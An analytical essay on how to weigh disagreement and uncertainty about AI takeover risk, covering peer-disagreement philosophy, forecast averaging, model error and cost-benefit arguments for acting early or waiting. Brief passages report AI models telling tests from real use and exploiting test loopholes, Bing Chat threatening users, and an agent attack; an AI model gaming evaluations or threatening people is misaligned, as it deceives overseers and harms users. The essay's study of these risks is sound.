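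## How far disagreement should change one's confidence

After eight weeks of debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the worried group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. When someone as clever and well informed as you has heard all your arguments and still gives a very different number, you have some reason to doubt your own. Philosophers disagree about how strong that reason is.

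### Splitting the difference

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out in their heads what each person owes for dinner. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Christensen thinks both should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Similarly, if two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move toward the other's estimate.

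Christensen uses a medical example to argue against simply concluding that both sides are reasonable. Two doctors have examined the same patient. One gives a diagnosis a 65% chance and the other gives it 35%, and the treatment is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports 35% just as well, it seems wrong to order the treatment merely because that doctor happened to arrive at 65%. People who advise governments about AI are in a similar position, since others will bear the consequences if they are wrong.

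*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the "equal weight view", on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. Elga defines a peer as someone you would expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of horse races, and each time you disagree you think you are 70% likely to be right. After 100 disagreements, you would credit yourself with about 70 correct calls and your peer with 30. It would be absurd to conclude from this that you were the better judge without having checked a single result.

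Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people were judging. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly, and the other misreads it and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though the evidence still supports 20%. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, the equal weight view would count their new estimate of 80% as reasonable. Kelly doubts that averaging two misreadings can make it so. Any group whose members mostly consult one another, whether AI safety researchers or sceptics, could settle on a mistaken estimate in the same way.

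Kelly still thinks people should take their opponents' opinions into account. In 2005 he doubted that a peer's opinion adds much once you have all the evidence behind it, but he now thinks a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people make of it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom call it unsound. He thinks she should become less certain, even though she is right, because she cannot be sure that she is. A proof is such strong evidence that she should still believe it if only a few colleagues doubt it. Nobody has anything like a proof about AI takeover, so even on Kelly's view people should give considerable weight to informed opponents.

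### Whether the two sides are peers

Elga's view requires less in practice than it seems to. He describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too and does not consider her a peer on it. If Ann tried to set aside her views on all these issues, she would have too little left to judge Beth by.

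The dispute over AI is similar, because the two groups in the experiment also disagreed about several linked questions, such as what goals AI would develop and how society would respond. A worried participant who thinks the sceptics are wrong about most of these questions has some reason to expect their final estimate to be wrong too.

The sceptics can make the same argument, which would let both groups keep their confidence unchanged. That conclusion is too convenient here, because the two groups have more in common than Ann and Beth do. They agreed, for example, that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, and they also answered many questions in which neither side had a stake. Elga accepts that people with this much in common should often move considerably towards each other's views.

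Philosophers disagree about the advice to become less confident when others disagree, so anyone who followed it consistently would have to become less confident in the advice itself. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, therefore recommends becoming less confident on many disputed matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement. Christensen admitted in an interview with the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM that he is probably a bit more confident in his view than the view allows.

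### The middle of 20% and 0.12%

People who agree to average two forecasts still have to choose a method. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is about 1 to 832. The geometric mean is 1 to the square root of 4 × 832, or about 1 to 58, which is a probability of 1.7%.

| Two estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
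| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 20% and 0.0012% | 10% | 0.17% |

The plain average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so it hardly matters whether the sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. A tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

The plain average is right if exactly one group has the correct picture of the world and each is equally likely to be that group. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, which averages to about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are reading the same evidence with random errors and are as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold.

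The geometric mean also stays the same whether one combines the estimates before or after people learn something new. Suppose both groups hear news that they agree is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Their estimates rise to 56% and 0.6%, and the geometric mean is 8% in either order. The plain average is 28% if each group updates first, but 36% if one averages first. This is less of a flaw than it looks. The worried group thought the news more likely, so the news is also evidence for their view. If their estimate gets more weight for this, the average is 36% in either order.

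The way estimates are averaged can change the conclusion. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argues that averages mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the online discussion, a reader complained that the essay was far too confident in the geometric mean, and Bates agreed that there was a reasonable argument for plain averages too. The reader had a point, because someone who is 60% sure of living in a safe world still has to plan for the 40% chance that they don't.

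In the experiment, the two groups had read the same material but started from different pictures of how the world changes, which favours the plain average. But the groups need not be weighted equally. If the worried group has only an 8% chance of having the right picture, the plain average gives 1.7%. Most of the argument over averaging is therefore about how much to trust each group.

### Who counts as an expert

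Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems are built, but the later steps of Carlsmith's argument also concern armies, governments and public reactions. Superforecasters have good records on short-term questions about world affairs, though they may know little about AI. Safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments for catastrophe, but many of them chose the field because those arguments had convinced them.

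This kind of selection can make a case look stronger than it is. Nuño Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, quotes a colleague who compares AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so its defenders have an answer ready for every common objection. Suppose 1,000 able people hear the case for AI risk and 100 find it convincing. If half of those 100 make a career of it and 1% of the other 900 write a rebuttal, the published debate will have 50 people on one side and 9 on the other, even though 90% of those who heard the case were not convinced.

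Selection does not show that the case is wrong. The same colleague points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up a large stock of answers to creationists. Sempere himself puts the risk of doom at around 10%, and he objects to estimates of 70% or 80%. He also distrusts the way people become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, which he attributes to social pressure. They may also be learning more about AI there, and we can't tell from the change of opinion alone how much each explains.

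Agreement is weaker evidence when people share sources or methods. Elga says that if 99 peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, their view should far outweigh your own. But they should count for much less if they all learned the subject from the same few books and blogs. The same applies to superforecasters, since many of them start from how often similar things have happened before.

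Money could bias people in either direction. Someone with shares in an AI company has a reason to play down a danger that might bring regulation, and someone whose grant depends on the danger being taken seriously has a reason to play it up. Employees who do safety research at these companies may have both incentives.

Some AI researchers would ignore the superforecasters because they have underestimated AI progress. That record is a good reason to distrust their forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability, but a weaker reason to dismiss their reviews of Carlsmith's report. Their low overall probability came mainly from the later steps of his argument, on which no forecaster has a track record. Still, people who underestimate what AI can do may also underestimate how it would fare against governments.

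Carlsmith moved only a little toward them. He gave several reasons:

- The arguments in their written reviews had not changed his mind much.
- He was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.
- He already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.
- The last step, whether losing power would be a catastrophe, is partly a matter of ethics.

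The third reason is a good one, because an opinion you expected should move you less than a surprising one. Suppose Carlsmith had held a 10% estimate, thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come in lower, and would have gone up to 14% if they hadn't. To be consistent, he would have to fall to 9% when they did, since 80% of 9% plus 20% of 14% is 10%. (The numbers are invented, but Carlsmith uses this reasoning to explain why he had to move at least somewhat.)

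The first reason is weaker, as he partly concedes. He thinks much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, which may be where good forecasters have the biggest advantage and the most difficulty writing down their reasons. But the forecasters may not have thought about the question as hard as the length of these exercises suggests. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled that their subgroup barely argued.

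### When the argument itself may be wrong

People can also lower their confidence without consulting anyone, by allowing for mistakes in their own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance of disaster only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

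P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out an important reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

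Very low estimates are the most vulnerable to errors in the argument behind them. A safety analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of destroying the Earth in one particular way below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's having survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. After they corrected this, the estimated risk was even lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below one in 10^40, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to justify.

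Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can raise or lower an estimate of risk. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a 0.1% risk from AI, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is 0.09% plus 0.5%, or about 0.6%, which is six times the sceptic's original estimate. Now suppose a pessimist's argument gives a 95% risk, with a 20% chance of being flawed and the same 5% risk if it is. The total is 76% plus 1%, or 77%, which raises the chance of survival from 5% to 23%.

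The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument fails.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Sceptic's 0.1% becomes | Pessimist's 95% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 77% |
| 50% | 5% | 86% |

The sceptic's answer varies fiftyfold depending on this one guess. Ben Garfinkel suggests that guesses like it explain much of the huge range in estimates of AI risk. Some worried people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as if they start near 50% and need evidence to lower their estimate. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and would need evidence to become more worried. When a danger is hard to analyse, the evidence cannot move either group very far.

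Garfinkel adds that someone who sees a 10% chance of such a danger should expect a 90% chance of becoming less worried if the question is ever settled. That person can still reasonably worry about it more than about better-understood dangers, because nobody has yet been able to rule it out.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, applies a similar standard to optimists. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for overconfidence but put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at only 2.6%. Harms replies that this is also a very confident view, which many people the blogger respects don't share. Whether 2.6% is too confident depends again on the starting point.

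A sceptic can often strengthen their case more by adding a second argument with different weaknesses than by improving the first. Suppose a sceptic has two good arguments, one that AI won't want power and another that it couldn't beat governments, and either alone would keep the risk to 0.1% if sound. If each has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, both fail only 1% of the time. If the risk is 5% when no argument holds, the total risk is about 0.15% with both arguments, compared with 0.59% with only one.

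### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species or anything much like it. The second is to use a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which they say produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

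They argue that a forecaster's good record wouldn't help much, because it is weak evidence of accuracy about very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability, while another also knows it but never reports a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks enormously and still have an excellent record.

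This argument is strong when the dispute is whether a risk is 1% or one in a million, but it is less useful against an estimate of 20%. Someone who gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events whose true probability is 1% would expect about ten to happen. Probably none or one will, so the overestimate soon becomes clear. However, those 50 events would be elections and wars, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over to AI.

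Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. Some people go into the field because they believe AI can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. They mostly leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. A government must be able to explain a burdensome policy to the people it affects.

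One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. This is a good objection to their conclusion, though it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. Their point about burden of proof has a similar problem, because allowing a company to build something that might kill its neighbours also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably object.

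Governments often have to make decisions without good estimates of risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had to warn of danger without large statistical trials. It argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let others track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress and object only to using them to infer the risk of extinction.

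Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth if nobody intervenes is well defined. The risk from AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway. Suppose the risk is 40% without a serious response and 5% with one. A forecaster who thinks a serious response is 80% likely will report a 12% risk. If officials then decide that 12% is too low to act on, a serious response becomes less likely, and the forecast will have been too low.

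Officials may also interpret the same number differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve that label for a p(doom) about a thousand times lower.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

One way to be more honest about weak evidence is to give a range. Christensen mentions a common proposal in philosophy that the most reasonable attitude to a claim may be a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%. Evidence can still change such a range. News that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would move it to about 3% to 43%. But no evidence would change a range of 0% to 100%, so too cautious a range makes learning impossible.

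The extreme version of this caution is named after the economist Frank Knight. He distinguished three kinds of probability: those people can calculate, as with dice; those they can get from records, as with insurance; and mere estimates about situations that fit no known class. *Knightian uncertainty* now usually means the third kind, and some people conclude that nobody should put a number on it. Others answer that Knight himself allowed for estimates, and that anyone who acts as if the risk were negligible has made one without admitting it.

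The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks many arguments about AI risk go wrong because people follow different conventions for reporting such estimates. Under what he calls *inside-view norms*, people report the probability their own best model gives. Under *Knightian norms*, they also leave plenty of room for the possibility that the model is wrong in ways they can't foresee, or even that they are asking the wrong question. The pessimist in the earlier example could say 95% under the first convention and 77% under the second without changing any belief about AI. Sempere draws a similar line between what an argument implies and what someone believes all things considered, and suspects that some of the most worried people report only the former.

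Ngo suggests that worried researchers should say they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive, and then explain why. Listeners might translate that into 10%, 50% or 90%, but they could discuss the reasons without first agreeing on how well anyone can predict the future. Some readers replied that people differ not only in how they report their views but also in how much they think an unfamiliar future should lower their confidence. If so, averaging their numbers mixes different beliefs about AI with beliefs about forecasting.

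How precise an estimate needs to be depends on its use. A researcher quoted in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suggests first working out which probabilities would change a decision. If a government would act on any risk above 1%, an estimate of 2% to 20% is as useful as an estimate of 10%. If it would act only on a risk above 5%, it can't tell from the 2% to 20% range whether to act.

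## Whether uncertainty favours acting early or waiting

People draw opposite conclusions from not knowing how dangerous AI is. Some want governments to wait, because they oppose restricting a promising technology over a danger nobody can measure. Others say companies should hold off on building something that might kill everyone until somebody has measured the danger.

### Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues for going ahead with AI. Nobody foresaw much of what the printing press or fossil fuels would change, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many. He adds that long arguments about the future tend to make people gloomy, because it is much easier to describe how everything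 could be destroyed than how a transformed world would work.

Cowen's advice doesn't follow from agnosticism alone and rests on further claims. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are. He sees no prospect of an international agreement, so he thinks waiting could produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He also thinks AI might help people deal with other existential risks. He supports alignment research and has funded some. But according to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

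Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. One could list a hundred possibilities, such as that the aliens are traders, missionaries or long dead, and killing everyone would be only one of them. That would not make its probability 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

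History doesn't provide an agreed starting estimate of the risk either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. That count is generous, since some of those species may have evolved into the next. He estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

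Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a danger small. But his rule of assigning 50% when we know nothing leads to inconsistent probabilities. Someone who knew nothing about the aliens would have to give a 50% chance to their being killers, 50% to their being traders and 50% to their being dead, which adds up to 150%.

He also leaves much of Cowen's case unanswered. If a pause is impossible, or would only put a less careful country in the lead, then even a 33% risk is no reason to attempt one. But Cowen can't defend his claims about a pause by arguing that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, because then nobody could foresee how an American pause would affect China either. Both men need to compare the results of acting with the results of not acting.

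### What a measure has to achieve

The simplest way to make this comparison uses four quantities. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A measure costs *c* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. On average it prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

If the measure removes a tenth of the risk, the loss must be at least this many times the cost:

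| Probability of catastrophe | Break-even loss, as a multiple of the cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0.12% (the sceptics in the eight-week experiment) | about 8,300 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 20% (the worried group) | 50 |

American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, the death of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. That is 340,000 times the cost of a $10 billion measure, which therefore passes easily in every row. A $3 trillion measure would cost roughly a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year. The loss is only about 1,100 times that cost, so the measure clearly passes at 20%, barely passes at 1% and fails at 0.12%. The two groups could therefore agree on many cheap measures without settling their dispute about the risk.

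The calculation depends on the guess about *r*, which could be negative. Suppose a restriction has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 45% chance of raising it by a tenth, perhaps because it helps a reckless rival. On average it cuts the risk by only 1%, and every figure in the table becomes ten times as large. If the chances were reversed, no loss would be large enough to justify the restriction, and a larger loss would make it a worse idea. Cowen's point about China is strongest as an argument that a restriction could raise the risk.

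Jones (2025) uses the same value of life in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* to estimate how much spending would be justified. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its annual output, partly through efforts to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person.

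His model then allows for spending that is not very effective. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which is unavoidable, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of them. It is also zero under the original assumptions if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

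These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of costs included, spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above roughly 2%, assuming the spending worked as well as Jones supposes.

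That last assumption matters as much as the probability. In Jones's model, $10 billion would remove about 0.01% of the risk, while the example above assumed that it would remove 10%. A few well-chosen measures might reduce the risk far more per dollar than the average spending in Jones's model, but nobody has good evidence about how much more.

None of these calculations gives any weight to future generations, and *Longtermism's Limited Role* leaves them out deliberately. An argument that counts everyone who might ever live implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk even slightly, and Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't act on that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

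### When uncertainty itself matters

How sure anyone is about *p* makes no difference in the formula. A risk known to be 10% and one equally likely to be 0% or 20% have the same average, so they justify the same measures. Uncertainty can count for or against acting only for some reason outside the formula, and there are three main candidates.

People may dislike unknown odds. Most would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, even though they have no reason to expect black from the second urn. Someone who felt this way about AI might give extra weight to the worst plausible estimate, and treat a takeover risk of 1% to 20% as closer to 20%. But the effects of restricting AI are uncertain too. A dislike of unknown odds favours whichever option people understand better, and it isn't obvious whether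 that is restricting AI or waiting.

Losses may also grow faster than the hazard itself. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes pollution that does little harm until it passes a threshold and then becomes catastrophic. Suppose the damage from a faulty AI system equals the square of how far it spreads before anyone notices. A spread of 2 does 4 units of damage. If the spread is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it still averages 2, but the damage is either 1 or 9, which averages 5. Uncertainty about the spread therefore raises the expected damage.

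Pindyck thinks an unknown threshold is a reason to intervene earlier and more strongly, but he asks how far to take this, and whether, for example, countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to 1930 levels. The costs of prevention can rise steeply too, since the first reductions in pollution are often cheap and the last ones extremely expensive. This reasoning supports early limits on AI but counts against very extreme ones.

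Finally, someone who is uncertain may be able to learn more before deciding. This is the most important of the three reasons, and both sides appeal to it.

### Waiting to learn

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land that nobody could later restore. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the reasoning using a two-period model. The same reasoning applies to building a powerful AI system that nobody could later switch off.

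Suppose the system would bring a gain of 10 this decade. After that, it has an 80% chance of bringing a further gain of 60 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 200, so the later result averages 8. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Choice | This decade | Later, on average | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, find out whether it is safe, and build only if it is | 0 | 48 | 48 |

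Building now is worth 18 and waiting is worth 48, but someone who forgets that they might learn something by waiting will value it at only 8 and choose to build. The difference between 48 and 8 is the *quasi-option value*, the extra value waiting has because people can use what they learn. It equals the expected loss they avoid, which is 20% of 200.

If the research never raised false alarms, waiting would still be better as long as it caught more than a quarter of dangerous systems. But if the gain this decade were 50, building now would be worth 58, while waiting would still be worth 48. Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, and that irreversibility is one consideration to weigh against the others.

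They also note that the argument for waiting depends on how people learn. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people can learn only by developing something, the case for developing at least some of it is stronger.

AI research involves both kinds of learning. Theorists can study goals and incentives without training anything, and engineers can improve their tests on old models. But investigators learned from the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had built agents capable of it. Fisher and Hanemann then ask how much development is needed, since an exploratory well is much smaller than an oil field. Ideally, developers would stop just short of the dangerous level and study what they had, but this is hard if, as with Pindyck's threshold, nobody knows where that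 level is.

So far the argument has been about waiting to build, but governments can also wait to regulate. Pindyck explains that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Permanent damage is a reason to adopt a policy early. But a policy also has costs that nobody can recover, such as the money power companies spend on filters or, in the OECD's example, the cost of equipment that has only one use. These costs are a reason to wait for better evidence.

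AI regulation could do lasting harm. Researchers might move abroad, or a country might lose a lead it can't regain. An agency might also protect its own powers, and large companies might defend rules that keep out smaller rivals. Still, these harms are much easier to reverse than extinction. A legislature can give a law an expiry date, and a country that falls behind can try to catch up. This difference favours early restrictions if the harm they do is otherwise similar in size to the harm they might prevent, but it doesn't justify a restriction that would do great harm and achieve almost nothing.

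The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive in time to act on it. If a law takes two years to pass and the first convincing sign of danger comes one year before people lose control, a government that waits for the sign will be a year late. Faster AI progress makes this more likely.

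The evidence could also get worse. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. People who wait to learn about AI are not guaranteed to know more later, unlike people in the wilderness example, who know more about the land in the second period than in the first.

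### A remote possibility in 1939

Physicists faced a similar choice before the Second World War. In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. He suspected that the fragments would release more neutrons, which could make a chain reaction and a bomb possible, and he wanted to keep this from the Germans. Only a few weeks earlier, even he had given up on chain reactions and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

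Yudkowsky and Soares write in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on their book's website, that Szilard then took his worry to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who passed it on to Enrico Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", meaning about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means people may die.

Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing it down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The argument was short because Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium to test the idea. In March, he and Walter Zinn took a single afternoon to find the neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction.

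The physicists next disagreed about whether to publish. They could end their secrecy at any time, but they couldn't restore it after publishing. Szilard still wanted to wait after a French team published similar results, but Fermi now saw no point in waiting. The head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish, partly because he wrongly believed the secret was already out.

The story shows why an unlikely danger can deserve an immediate and inexpensive test. People remember Szilard's warning because he was right, so the story is weaker evidence that such dangers usually turn out to be real. AI researchers also have no experiment as decisive as his. Szilard could detect the neutrons without building a bomb, but nobody can observe how a superintelligence would behave until one exists. Tests on weaker systems help only if stronger ones behave similarly.

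### Avoiding the worst case

A strong form of the *precautionary principle* holds that people should not do anything that might cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would forbid everything, including inaction, which can also cause serious harm. For example, building AI might kill people, but refusing to build it might let people die of diseases it could have cured.

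Sunstein has defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign a probability to a catastrophic danger, it may be reasonable for them to choose the option with the least bad worst case. They should still consider what they would give up by doing so and whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

This version can give an answer where the strong form can't, provided that one option has a clearly worse worst case. If the choice were between possible extinction and a few more years without new medicines, it would favour waiting. But if one country stops while another carries on, extinction is still possible. The first country's options then have the same worst case, so the principle doesn't favour either. Its government has to judge which option makes extinction less likely, and that requires the probabilities that the principle was meant to do without.

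A rule based only on worst cases also leaves out what people lose by avoiding them. About 60 million people die every year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.075% risk of extinction. Someone who puts the total risk at 20% would think the delay worthwhile if it removed about 1/270 of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.12% would want it to remove more than 60%.

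This comparison is crude. It leaves out the loss of future generations, which would make extinction worse than the number of deaths suggests. It also treats every death alike, though most people who die each year are old and lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction would. But it shows that the benefits of AI can matter a great deal even to someone who cares only about saving lives. Jones found in an earlier paper that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered mortality.

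Another worry is that arguments about enormous losses can justify almost anything. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to create a quadrillion happy lives in return. You give the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. A quadrillion divided by a trillion is a thousand, so by a simple calculation, handing over the wallet creates a thousand happy lives on average. If you still hesitate, the stranger can promise more.

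Most estimates of AI risk are far too high for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to apply. Roughly one American home in 400 has a fire in a given year, and people consider it reasonable to insure against that. Even the sceptics' 0.12% estimate of AI risk is about half that rate. The objection has more force against arguments that multiply a one-in-a-billion risk by trillions of future people, which is another reason to check whether a policy makes sense for people alive now.

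It can also apply when *p* is large but *r* is tiny. Suppose the risk is 20% and someone claims that a conference will reduce it by one part in a billion. If the calculation includes enough future people, the conference looks worthwhile. But the size of the risk doesn't make the claimed reduction more credible, and nobody could know that the conference wouldn't increase the risk by one part in a billion instead.

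### How much evidence to demand

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", such as strict AI rules, the evidence of the risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard". They fear that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They recommend measuring *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds to that of existing technologies such as search engines. They also want a blueprint that matches possible discoveries to possible responses, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do in each case.

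The blueprint is a good way to shorten the delay between evidence and action. Marginal risk is a useful idea for misuse, because a criminal who can already find a recipe online gains little from a chatbot that repeats it. It helps much less with takeover, because existing tools such as search engines have no goals that could lead them to disempower people, and so provide no baseline for comparison.

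Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they say they need. Companies know most about their own systems and have reasons to keep quiet. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and many academic researchers have received money from technology companies. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had industry ties that the statement did not disclose.

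They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the critics of AI regulation are wrong. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people. The evidence for AI takeover is much weaker, so a request for more research can be reasonable here even if it was an excuse when tobacco companies made it.

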